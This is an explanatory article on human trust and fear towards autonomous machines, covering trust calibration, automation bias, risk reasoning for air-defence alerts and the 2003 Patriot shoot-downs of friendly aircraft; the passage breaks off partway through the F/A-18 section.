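# Human Fear and Trust Towards Autonomous Machines in Military and Safety-Critical Work

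## What trust and fear of a machine mean

Many machines now sense their surroundings and act without waiting for a person. Air-defence systems launch missiles at targets that their own radar has found, and robots move heavy parts on factory floors where people also work. People who operate or stand near these machines sometimes have only seconds to accept or stop what a machine is about to do.

Suppose an operator is at an air-defence console when a new track appears. The system labels the track an incoming missile and begins a ten-second countdown to launch. She has one button, which cancels the launch. If she presses it and the label is correct, the missile may kill the people she is there to defend, but if she doesn't and the label is wrong, the system may shoot down a friendly aircraft. She cannot check the label herself in ten seconds, so she has to decide how far to rely on the system.

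### Trust, reliance and fear

The dominant definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the machine act or following its advice. Other writers have used "trust" to mean the willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See arrange these concepts in a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, an operator may believe that her system rarely mislabels a track. That belief supports her trust, which supports an intention to let the system fire. She then relies on the system by not pressing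 the button to stop it.

Something can interrupt the sequence at any step, so trust does not always lead to reliance. Lee and See mention operators who trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. An air-defence crew with its system in manual mode when an attack begins could be in that position. Reliance can also come from something other than trust. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) mentions an automated plant whose operators switched to manual control at night unless managers stayed to watch. Bainbridge connects the habit with the operators' pride in their skill, so it may not have reflected doubts about the machine. But the hours of automatic running on a shift with managers present would not have been a good measure of the operators' trust.

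Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the machine can do in the situation at hand, so trust in a poor machine can be both low and calibrated. Overtrust is more trust than the machine's performance warrants. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is less trust than the performance warrants. Their example is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit. Trust also has to be calibrated to specific functions and conditions, because a machine may be good at one function and bad at another, or good in clear weather and bad in a storm. A person whose trust reflects only the machine's average performance will sometimes trust it too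 much and sometimes too little.

Fear is an emotional response to a perceived threat, which may or may not match the real danger. It is different from low trust. The paper-mill operators could reject a controller without fearing it, and the operator at the console may fear the incoming missile while trusting the system that will shoot it down. A person under an enemy's armed drone may fear it because he is certain that it works well. Trust in Lee and See's sense hardly applies to him, because he does not depend on the drone for any goal of his own.

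### Automatic, semi-automatic and supervised operation

How a person relies on a machine depends on how the two share the work. In automatic operation, the machine carries out the whole sequence, from sensing to action, without waiting for anyone. In semi-automatic operation, it does part of the sequence, such as finding and labelling a target, and a person must approve or perform the last step. In supervised operation, which engineers call supervisory control, the machine runs automatically while a person watches and can step in. The boundaries are loose, and *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) also applies the term "supervisory control" to software that offers a single recommendation for a person to accept or reject. Many systems mix modes, and Lee and See note that reliance is often a matter of degree.

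The mode determines what happens when an operator does nothing. If the system fires unless she stops it, freezing at the console lets the missile launch, so she has relied on the machine. If the system needs her approval to fire, freezing prevents the launch. Fear that makes her hesitate can therefore produce reliance in one mode and refusal in the other, even if her opinion of the machine is the same in both.

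A passive tool such as a hammer raises few of these problems, because it moves only when its user moves it and the user can see everything it will do. Automation, as Lee and See define it, actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, so a person has to predict it. A machine that reacts to people is even harder to predict, because their movements are among its inputs. A worker who steps towards a robot arm with a presence sensor may change what the arm does next, so he has to guess both what the sensor has detected and how the arm will respond.

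Lee and See argue that trust guides people's reliance on automation most when the automation is too complex to understand completely and when no procedure covers the situation. They also argue that people respond to technology partly as they respond to other people. They cite research by Clifford Nass and a colleague in which software with directive phrasing appealed to dominant users and software with tentative phrasing appealed to submissive ones. That finding is about ordinary computer programs, so it is weak evidence about weapons or industrial robots.

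### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort a person's grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Lee had earlier used this scheme with Moray.

Performance is what the machine does and has done, including how reliable and predictable it is. The operator learns about it from experience, such as a month of exercises in which the system labelled nearly every track correctly. Process is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation. The operator draws on process if she knows which features of a track lead to the label "missile" and can judge whether something harmless might share them. Purpose is why the designers built the machine and whether people are using it as intended. A system designed for use against large aircraft may do badly against small drones, and the operator can take this into account only if someone has told her.

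The corresponding grounds for trust between people are ability, integrity and benevolence. A machine has no goodwill, so trust based on purpose has to rest on its designers' intentions. Zuboff's field study of workers adapting to new technology, which Lee and See also cite, found that trust depended first on trial and error, then on understanding how the technology operated, and finally on a leap of faith.

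The three grounds also support each other. An operator who sees good results may infer that the method is sound, and one who understands the method can estimate how well the machine will perform in a new situation. Trust tends to be more stable when it rests on several grounds rather than one. The evidence for this comes mainly from research on trust between people, which Lee and See extend to machines. If the extension holds, it is important for weapons, because their operators may have a long record of performance from exercises and almost none from combat.

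### Misuse, disuse, complacency and automation bias

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named four ways people handle automation. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, and disuse means neglecting or underusing it, often because of false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the real event is, even though that rarity and the consequences of each kind of error affect whether an alert deserves a response. Abuse means that designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, which makes the operator's job a by-product of the automation. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an operator's error with a machine sometimes results from an earlier design error.

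Misuse and disuse are behaviours, while overtrust and undertrust are attitudes. The behaviours and attitudes often occur together, but a crew with too many tasks may fail to check a machine that nobody in the crew trusts.

Parasuraman and Riley describe two results of misuse, biased decisions and failures of monitoring, and later research has examined both at length. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output over other available evidence. The operator at the console would show it if she let the system fire because of its label even though a radio call had just told her about a friendly aircraft in the area. A person can also show it by taking no action because no alarm has sounded, although another instrument plainly displays the problem. Complacency is checking too little on a machine that has usually worked. In the clearest cases of automation bias, the person has the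 contrary evidence in front of them and gives it too little weight, whereas a complacent person has not looked for it.

People who are more inclined to trust automation may also be better at noticing its failures. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to trust automation. When an automated system's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using, but say this explanation merits investigation.

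### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge places much of the responsibility for complacency on the design of the job rather than on the operator. She wrote about process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her argument starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer automates whatever he can and leaves the operators the tasks he could not work out how to automate. The operators then have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

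Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator changes the state of a process with few actions, and the output moves smoothly to its new level, whereas a novice's output swings back and forth around the target. A former expert who has since only monitored may have become a novice again. Yet he takes control when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions, so he needs more skill than normal work requires. He also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge observes that manual operators may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before they take over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who has to act quickly after a period of monitoring does not have time for this and decides on minimal information.

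Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can watch instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. A traditional remedy is to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control may also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. The underlying contradiction is that engineers installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator has to judge whether it is doing the job properly.

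Bainbridge argues that the right response to a failure depends on how much time is available. If a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, only a reliable automatic response will work. If engineers cannot provide one, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she holds that they should not build the process. When there is somewhat more time, people can use responses they have practised often on a realistic simulator. She calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

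Her paper is a short argument based on earlier studies and plant experience, and she did not test it on weapons. But the reasoning applies fairly directly to the air-defence console, where an operator may have seen thousands of correct labels and never had to cancel a launch.

### How researchers measure trust and fear

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they infer it from what people report, what they do and how their bodies respond. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the methods in existing studies into these three groups.

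Most studies rely on questionnaires, in which people rate their agreement with statements about a machine. These come closest to measuring the attitude itself, but people who answer after the event may misremember it, and *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists recall bias among the method's weaknesses. Answering during the event requires people to stop work, which *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) describes as too intrusive for real operations. Many questionnaires also mix questions about trust as an attitude with questions about trust as an intention, according to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026), so a single score may combine the two.

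A high trust score does not show whether trust is calibrated. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 711 people about facial recognition in policing and 227 about biometric payment, after showing them short videos of the technology. They propose that moderate to high trust is healthy and that complete trust should count as a possible sign of overtrust. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but overtrust is a gap between trust and performance, and the surveys measured only trust. Respondents also did not use the systems during the study, so their stated trust could not be compared with how much they relied on the technology.

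Behavioural measures record what people do, such as whether they follow advice, how long they take to decide, and whether they choose manual or automatic control. Researchers can use them during real operations because nobody has to fill in a form. However, the same act can follow from high trust in one person and low trust in another. Studies that compare stated trust with behaviour have had mixed results. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites work by Yu and colleagues that found a strong relationship between the two, and work by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people's estimates of an aid's reliability did not match their use of it. Schmitt and colleagues gave people a conversational bot to help with comprehension questions, and found differences large enough that they coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

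Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the correlations between trust and dependence across people and found them quite low on average. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) describes the relationship as generally positive but notes that its strength varies widely and that workload and risk also affect whether people decide to use a machine. Together, these findings mean that an operator's score on a trust questionnaire is a poor guide to what that operator will do.

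Physiological measures avoid both the form and the ambiguous choice. The most common one in this setting is probably skin conductance, which rises as the sweat glands become more active. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that lower skin conductance goes with greater trust, and interprets the fall as a sign of lower mental load and emotional arousal. A rise may therefore mean that a task is hard or that a person is frightened. Heart rate has the same weakness, and physical effort also raises it. Neither signal identifies what a person is afraid of. An operator's pulse may quicken because of the missile, the machine, or a senior officer standing behind her. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) treats construct validity as the main criterion for any measure, meaning whether it captures what researchers think it captures. By that criterion, skin conductance and heart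 rate are weak evidence of fear unless the person's own account, or visible behaviour such as backing away, supports them.

Benk and Sokol point out that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are separate concepts, but researchers measure them in largely the same way, often by counting how many times people agree with an AI system and follow its predictions. In a typical experiment, researchers vary how trustworthy the system is, record how much people rely on it, and report the result as a finding about trust. But a participant may agree with the system because she trusts it, because she had already reached the same answer, or because disagreeing takes longer.

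Benk and Sokol also object that calibration requires a known correct answer, which many real decisions lack. They accept calibration for well-defined problems, which are common in the work with industrial automation where the idea originated. Whether a track is a missile does have a correct answer, so this objection is weaker at the console than it would be for a financial decision. Their paper argues its case without a new experiment, but the point about measurement does not need one. If the operator leaves the button alone for ten seconds, the system logs one instance of agreement, and it would log the same thing if she had frozen in fear or never noticed the countdown.

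## When fear of a machine is rational

A pilot who has to fly past his own side's air-defence battery may fear that it will misidentify his aircraft as a missile, as some pilots over Iraq did in 2003. Whether that fear is rational depends on whether the battery is dangerous to him, whether he has good evidence that it is, and whether acting on the fear will make him safer. The answers can differ, so a fear can be rational in one respect and irrational in another.

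### Danger, evidence and usefulness

Philosophers call an emotion fitting if its object has the property that the emotion responds to. Fear is fitting if its object is dangerous. *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* (Blatter, 2025) describes danger as a probability, greater than zero and less than one, of harm to something valued. An emotion is warranted if it seems fitting on the person's evidence, even when that evidence is misleading. If someone reasonably but falsely believes he has won the lottery, his joy is warranted but not fitting. Whether an emotion is useful is a separate question, which Blatter sets aside.

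Suppose a technician walks past an armed robot in a depot. A sign marks it as loaded and active, but a colleague has switched it off and left the sign up. The technician's fear is warranted because of the sign, but not fitting, because there is no danger. If the robot is active but has no sign, and he fears it only because it looks like a giant insect, his fear is fitting but unwarranted. That fear is useful if it keeps him out of the line of fire and harmful if it makes him run in front of a truck. A commander who tells a crew that fear of their system is bad for morale gives them a reason to control the fear, but no evidence that the system is safe.

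The word "probability" in the definition causes a difficulty. In Blatter's main example, a broker phones to say that the stock market has crashed, and the investor's phone battery dies before he hears whether his own stock fell. His money is already either lost or safe, so no objective chance of losing it remains, yet his fear seems reasonable. But if danger depended only on the probability that a person believes in, almost any fear would be fitting, including a groundless one. Blatter therefore stops defining warrant as a justified belief that the emotion fits, and instead explains fittingness in terms of warrant.

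Software raises the same difficulty. An error in the battery's program may cause it to label a particular aircraft on a particular route a missile. The program and the flight plan may determine the label before take-off, but the pilot doesn't know what it will be, so it would be odd to call his fear unreasonable because the program is deterministic. For people near machines, the practical question is usually how probable harm is, given their evidence. Nearly every powerful machine has a probability of harm "greater than zero", so the strength of the fear should depend on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

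### How fear goes with estimates of risk

Fear itself may affect a person's estimate of that probability. In *Fear, anger, and risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) predicted that fear and anger would have opposite effects on judgements of risk, although both are unpleasant, because each emotion comes with its own typical interpretation of events, or appraisal. Fear comes with a sense of uncertainty and little control over the outcome, while anger comes with a sense of certainty and control. Fearful people did make more pessimistic estimates and more cautious choices, and angry people made more optimistic estimates and riskier choices. The pattern appeared both in people who were generally fearful or angry and in people in whom the researchers had induced fear or anger.

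Only part of this has held up in a larger test. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the four original studies with 780 Americans online. More fearful people again gave less optimistic estimates of their own chances of events such as a heart attack or a doubled income. The association was stronger for events that were ambiguous in how far a person could predict or control them (regression coefficient −0.36) than for unambiguous ones (−0.14). But fear did not predict whether people chose a certain result or a gamble. Lu and colleagues did not repeat the study that had induced emotions, so their results don't show that fear caused the pessimism.

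Autonomous machines often create both conditions that go with fear. An operator may not know why the system chose a label, and she may have only seconds to stop it. Her fear may therefore reflect something true about her situation. The evidence on how fear affects estimates of danger is harder to apply to her, because the participants reported their general temperament and answered questions about ordinary life. If it does apply, a frightened operator will tend to give a higher estimate of whichever danger she fears, especially when a track is ambiguous. She would then be more likely to fire if she feared the missile, and more likely to cancel the launch if she feared killing a friendly pilot.

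### When to act on an alert

She needs a way to decide that doesn't depend on which danger frightens her more. One simple rule is to compare the expected loss from each choice. Let p be the probability, given all her evidence, that the track is a real missile. Let L_F be the loss from hitting a friend and L_M the loss from missing a threat. If she lets the system fire, she causes the loss L_F when the track is friendly, which has probability 1 − p. If she cancels, she suffers the loss L_M when the track is a missile, which has probability p. Firing has the lower expected loss when

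(1 − p) × L_F < p × L_M

Adding p × L_F to both sides and dividing by the total gives

p > L_F / (L_F + L_M)

If the two losses are equal, she should fire only if the track is more likely than not to be a missile. If the missile would kill 98 people at a base and the aircraft would be carrying a crew of two, the threshold is 2/100, so a 2% probability of a missile is enough to justify firing. If the aircraft would be an airliner with 190 people on board and the missile would kill a crew of ten, the threshold is 190/200, or 95%.

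The rule assumes that firing at a real missile always stops it. If an interceptor stops only half of the missiles, firing prevents half as much loss, so L_M in the formula has to be halved. If the two losses are otherwise equal, this raises the threshold from one half to two thirds. The rule also assumes that the operator must choose now. If she has time for a radio call, waiting may be better than either choice. Finally, the rule counts the losses to everyone, whereas an operator who fears blame may give extra weight to the error that would end her career.

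Most of the difficulty is in estimating p. Suppose a hypothetical machine detects 99% of missiles and misclassifies 0.5% of friendly aircraft as missiles. It works in a place where 200 friendly aircraft pass for each real missile, so for every 100 missiles there are 20,000 friendly aircraft. The machine raises 99 correct alerts and 100 false ones (0.5% of 20,000). An alert therefore has a 99/199 probability of being correct, just under 50%, even though the machine labels about 99.5% of all tracks correctly.

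The same machine gives very different alerts in other places:

| Friendly aircraft per missile | Correct alerts per 100 missiles | False alerts | Probability that an alert is correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 200 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |

An operator who learned to trust the alerts during a heavy attack, when there were two aircraft per missile, would be badly wrong to trust them equally on a quiet day, even though the machine and its accuracy on each type of track would not have changed. She would need to know how many friendly aircraft were in the area, which she couldn't learn from the label alone.

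Further evidence can help a great deal. Suppose she can send an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, to which 95% of friendly aircraft reply correctly and no missile does. Of the 100 friendly aircraft that set off false alerts, about five will fail to reply. An alert without a reply then has a 99/104 probability of being correct, or about 95%. But this calculation assumes that radar errors and IFF failures are independent. If the aircraft that look like missiles on radar are also the ones with broken IFF equipment, a missing reply is much weaker evidence than it seems.

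For the pilot, the relevant number is the machine's 0.5% chance of misclassifying him on each pass, not the fraction of its alerts that are false. If the battery fires automatically at every target it labels a missile, and its errors are independent, a pilot who passes it 100 times has a 39% chance of being fired on at least once. His fear would be fitting even though the machine correctly classifies 199 out of every 200 friendly aircraft.

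### What a clean record shows

In practice, neither the pilot nor the operator would know the 0.5% figure. They might know only that the battery has never misclassified a friendly aircraft in exercises. How much that record should reassure them depends on the number of trials.

A formula from medical statistics gives a rough upper limit on the rate of a failure that has not yet happened. If n independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n, provided that n is greater than 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication from an operation. They credit it to the statistician Hanley (1983).

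The number 3 comes from a short calculation. If a machine fails with probability q on each trial, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − q)^n. The upper limit is the value of q that makes this probability 5%. Setting (1 − q)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −3.00, to two decimal places. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is about 1%. The approximation is poor for small n. After ten trials without a failure, it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe it as very accurate for large n.

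This is a limit on what the record can rule out, not an estimate of the failure rate. A machine with 300 clean trials may have a failure rate of 1%, or one in a million, but a machine with a rate above 1% would have been unlikely to do so well. The battery would need about 600 clean passes to rule out the 0.5% rate in the invented example, and 30,000 to rule out a rate of one in 10,000.

Other knowledge may justify a lower estimate than the limit. If many similar batteries have very low error rates, and the new one differs only in its paint, 300 clean trials are not a reason to fear a 1% rate. *The Role of Informative Priors* covers this use of earlier knowledge. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also objects that the rule becomes too pessimistic when people combine several risks. For example, if a radar, a computer and a launcher have each run 300 times without failing,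 adding their separate limits gives a 3% limit for a failure in any of them. But the probability of all three clean runs is the product of three small probabilities, so the same 5% calculation gives a limit of only about 1%.

The larger problem for weapons is deciding which trials to count. The rule applies to independent trials under the conditions in which the machine will work next. Suppose a battery has tracked 1,000 friendly aircraft in exercises without an error, which gives a limit of 0.3%. Only 20 of those flights took place under the conditions of the next war, in a crowded sky with other radars operating nearby. Only those 20 trials count for the war, and the exact limit is about 14%. If none of the exercises resembled the war, the record sets no limit on the error rate there, and any reassurance has to come from understanding how the machine works.

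Repetition can also make a machine's record look stronger than it is. A thousand flights along the same route, with the same aircraft and software, may test only one situation. They would not reveal a software error that appears only in a different situation. Because identical machines share their software, that error could then appear in every battery at once.

A person can therefore have good grounds to fear a machine in new conditions even if it has never failed. But a lack of relevant trials leaves a wide range of possible failure rates, so it doesn't show that the machine is dangerous. Certainty of disaster goes beyond the evidence as much as certainty of safety does.

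### The operator and the person in range

If the operator has doubts, she can look for a second source of evidence, ask for more time or cancel the launch. Her fear is useful if it makes her check a label she would otherwise have accepted, but it may not help if the countdown ends before she can check anything.

The pilot in range can do much less. He can't see how the system has labelled him, and he has no button to press. He can check before take-off that his IFF equipment works, keep to an agreed route, or ask his commanders to switch the battery to a mode in which a person must approve each launch. A civilian on the ground often has none of these options and may not know that a machine is operating nearby. People in this position can fear the machine exactly as much as the danger warrants and still be unable to reduce the danger.

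Lack of control can also be evidence of danger. In the invented example, suppose an operator has to approve every launch and recognises nine out of ten false labels. The risk to a friendly aircraft falls from 0.5% to 0.05% per pass, and from 39% to about 5% over 100 passes. A pilot who fears the battery more when it is in automatic mode would be responding to a real difference. He would be wrong to take comfort from an operator who has ten seconds and no independent information, because she may approve nearly everything. His safety depends on whether her control works, which he can seldom find out from the cockpit.

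The operator and the pilot also face different risks. The operator may die if a missile gets through, and the pilot may die if the machine mislabels the aircraft. If the battery's commander lowers the threshold for firing, the operator becomes safer and the pilot is in more danger. They can agree on every probability and still want the machine set differently, so a disagreement about the setting doesn't prove that either is irrational.

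### Dread and the unknown

Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) helps explain why some machines frighten people more than others that kill as often. Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards on a range of characteristics, and the ratings tended to fall into two groups. Dread risk covers hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show their harm. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated, whereas experts' judgements of risk followed estimates of yearly deaths more closely.

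An armed autonomous machine has many of these characteristics. The people in range can't control it, it can kill, and those who face the danger may not be the ones it protects. It is also new, and its reasons for choosing a target are hard to observe. Slovic's findings suggest that people will strongly fear such machines, but the findings alone can't show whether that fear is excessive.

Some of the characteristics are relevant to danger. A shared software error could make many machines fail at once, and a new machine has a short record. Others are less useful guides to danger. An unfair risk is no more likely to kill anyone than a fair one of the same size, although people may have good moral reasons to object to it. *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, in Science News, reports Slovic's view that relying on emotion to judge a risk often works well but can go wrong.

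### When fear leads to a greater danger

The best-known example of fear causing harm comes from road deaths in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, argued that many Americans avoided flying because they dreaded another attack, that some drove instead, and that the extra driving killed people. He uses "dread risk" more narrowly than Slovic, to mean an unlikely event that kills many people at once.

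Air travel fell by 20% in October 2001 compared with a year earlier, and by 17% and 12% in the next two months. Road travel grew by about 3% in the 12 months after the September 11 attacks, up from 0.9% a year before them. In the first three months, it grew by 5.2% on rural interstate highways, where people drive long distances. Gigerenzer compared the number of fatal crashes with the average for the previous five years, adjusted for a slight increase earlier in 2001. He found 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected over 12 months, and estimated that they caused 1,595 deaths. That is about six times the 256 passengers who died on the four hijacked flights. He noted that a study of this kind can't rule out every other explanation.

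Other researchers disputed the estimate. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes an analysis by Su and colleagues, who pointed out that American driving had grown by an average of 2.91% a year since 1970, so growth of 2.9% in late 2001 was normal. Su and colleagues found a rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, where driving had not increased significantly. They suggested that stress after the attacks had made people drive worse. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with figures for each state. Monthly driving per inhabitant had risen by 27.2 miles in late 2001, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Deaths increased most where driving increased most, and proximity to New York did not predict them well.

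The estimated size of the effect also depends on the comparison. Gigerenzer's first estimate was 353 extra deaths from October to December 2001. Sivak and Flannagan, in *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*, estimated 1,018 for the same three months, using the trend from earlier in the year. A critique subtitled *An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* questioned whether national totals could support the inference, since they don't show whether the people who died had given up a flight. The state figures make the explanation more plausible, but they are still totals, and the exact number of deaths remains uncertain.

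In other countries, fear did harm where people could easily switch to a more dangerous way to travel. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but road traffic and road deaths also fell. After the London bombings of July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1% fewer underground journeys and 10.6% more bicycle journeys than expected. In the second half of the year, 214 more cyclists were injured or killed than predicted, while car casualties did not rise.

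The American drivers also show that a fear can have some evidence behind it without being useful. A traveller in late 2001 had some reason to doubt the old safety record of flying, since attackers had just used airliners in a way that few people had planned for. That could have justified some fear, but not driving across the country. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that driving 12 miles is about as likely to kill a person as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. The drive is about 3,000 miles, so flying would have had to become roughly 250 times as dangerous before driving was safer. A traveller could therefore be very unsure about the new risk and still know that flying was the better choice.

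People who fear an autonomous machine rarely know of a margin like that. A crew may switch a battery to manual mode for fear that it will shoot down a friendly aircraft. If hurried operators misidentify 1% of aircraft and the machine misidentifies 0.5%, the switch doubles the danger to pilots. If the operators misidentify 0.1%, it reduces the danger by 80%. To choose well, the crew needs both error rates under the same conditions and an estimate of how many more incoming missiles would get through in manual mode. Without those figures, the American example is a reason to compare the alternatives, but not a general reason to leave the machine on.

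A factory worker who stays outside a robot's fence because he overestimates the danger loses little, as long as his job doesn't require him to go in. But a pilot who avoids a friendly air-defense battery may have to fly a longer route and spend more time within range of enemy missiles, so acting on his fear makes sense only if the battery is the greater of the two dangers.

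## Patriot missile crews and the pilots above them, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. The Army fielded it in 1984 to defend against aircraft, but since the 1991 Gulf War has used it mainly against tactical ballistic missiles, which have a short range and can arrive at up to three times the speed of sound. The reports of the Army's boards of inquiry are classified, so what is publicly known about the two losses comes from official summaries, later Army research and journalism.

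### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, which is a compartment on a truck where two soldiers sit side by side at screens. The battalion's command post, called the Information and Coordination Central, directs several batteries.

An engagement starts when the radar detects an object and follows it as a track. The computer compares the track's speed, height and flight path with the profiles of known threats, and checks whether the object has answered an IFF query. It then displays a symbol that marks the track as a friend, an unknown object or a particular kind of threat. A ballistic missile symbol means danger to the troops the battery protects, while an anti-radiation missile symbol means danger to the battery and its own crew, because that missile homes in on radar signals.

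The soldiers can question the label. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) describes the controls from his time as a television reporter with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait. An operator uses a joystick to "hook" a track and begin identifying it. Another control shows more data on the track, including whether it is moving as fast as a missile or only as fast as an aircraft. If the crew has a working voice or data link, it can also ask other units what they see.

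In semi-automatic mode, the system doesn't fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort the interceptor in flight. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The two modes correspond roughly to level five, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and level six, where it gives the operator a limited time to veto.

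In practice, the gap between semi-automatic and automatic mode is wider than one level suggests. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he calls automatic mode mostly "all-or-none" because it gives operators few points at which they can influence the computer's reasoning. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in airspace that friendly aircraft also use, and the Army at first told units not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles come too fast for semi-automatic operation, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi missiles in 1991 and again in 2003.

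As a further safeguard, crews can keep a battery's launchers on "standby" instead of "ready", which prevents the battery from firing in automatic mode.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. The pilot had just begun his descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft and killed both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The most detailed public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry.

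The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad because they covered the many available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.

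The battery queried the track and got no reply. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's system before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but there was no firm evidence that the system had answered any query during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The inquiry considered this a contributory factor, although Mode 1 would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system.

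The crew had few other sources of information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The minute is probably more reliable, unless the two figures measure different intervals. The ministry's inquiry had witness statements and shared information with the American investigators, while Hawley mentions his figure only in passing. The difference matters because a crew could make a radio call in a minute but could do little in ten seconds.

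The Patriot crew fired on the Tornado, and the American and British investigations both found that they had followed the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, one of which was that planners had routed the Tornado without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

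The crew had little evidence besides the computer's label, so it isn't obvious that they showed automation bias. Their IFF query went unanswered, which seemed to confirm the label, but a missing reply was one of the criteria for that label, so the query added less evidence than it appeared to. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. To wait, they would have had to doubt the label while believing that a missile was coming towards them.

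### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but someone had to bring the launchers to ready before they could fire. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look at each target.

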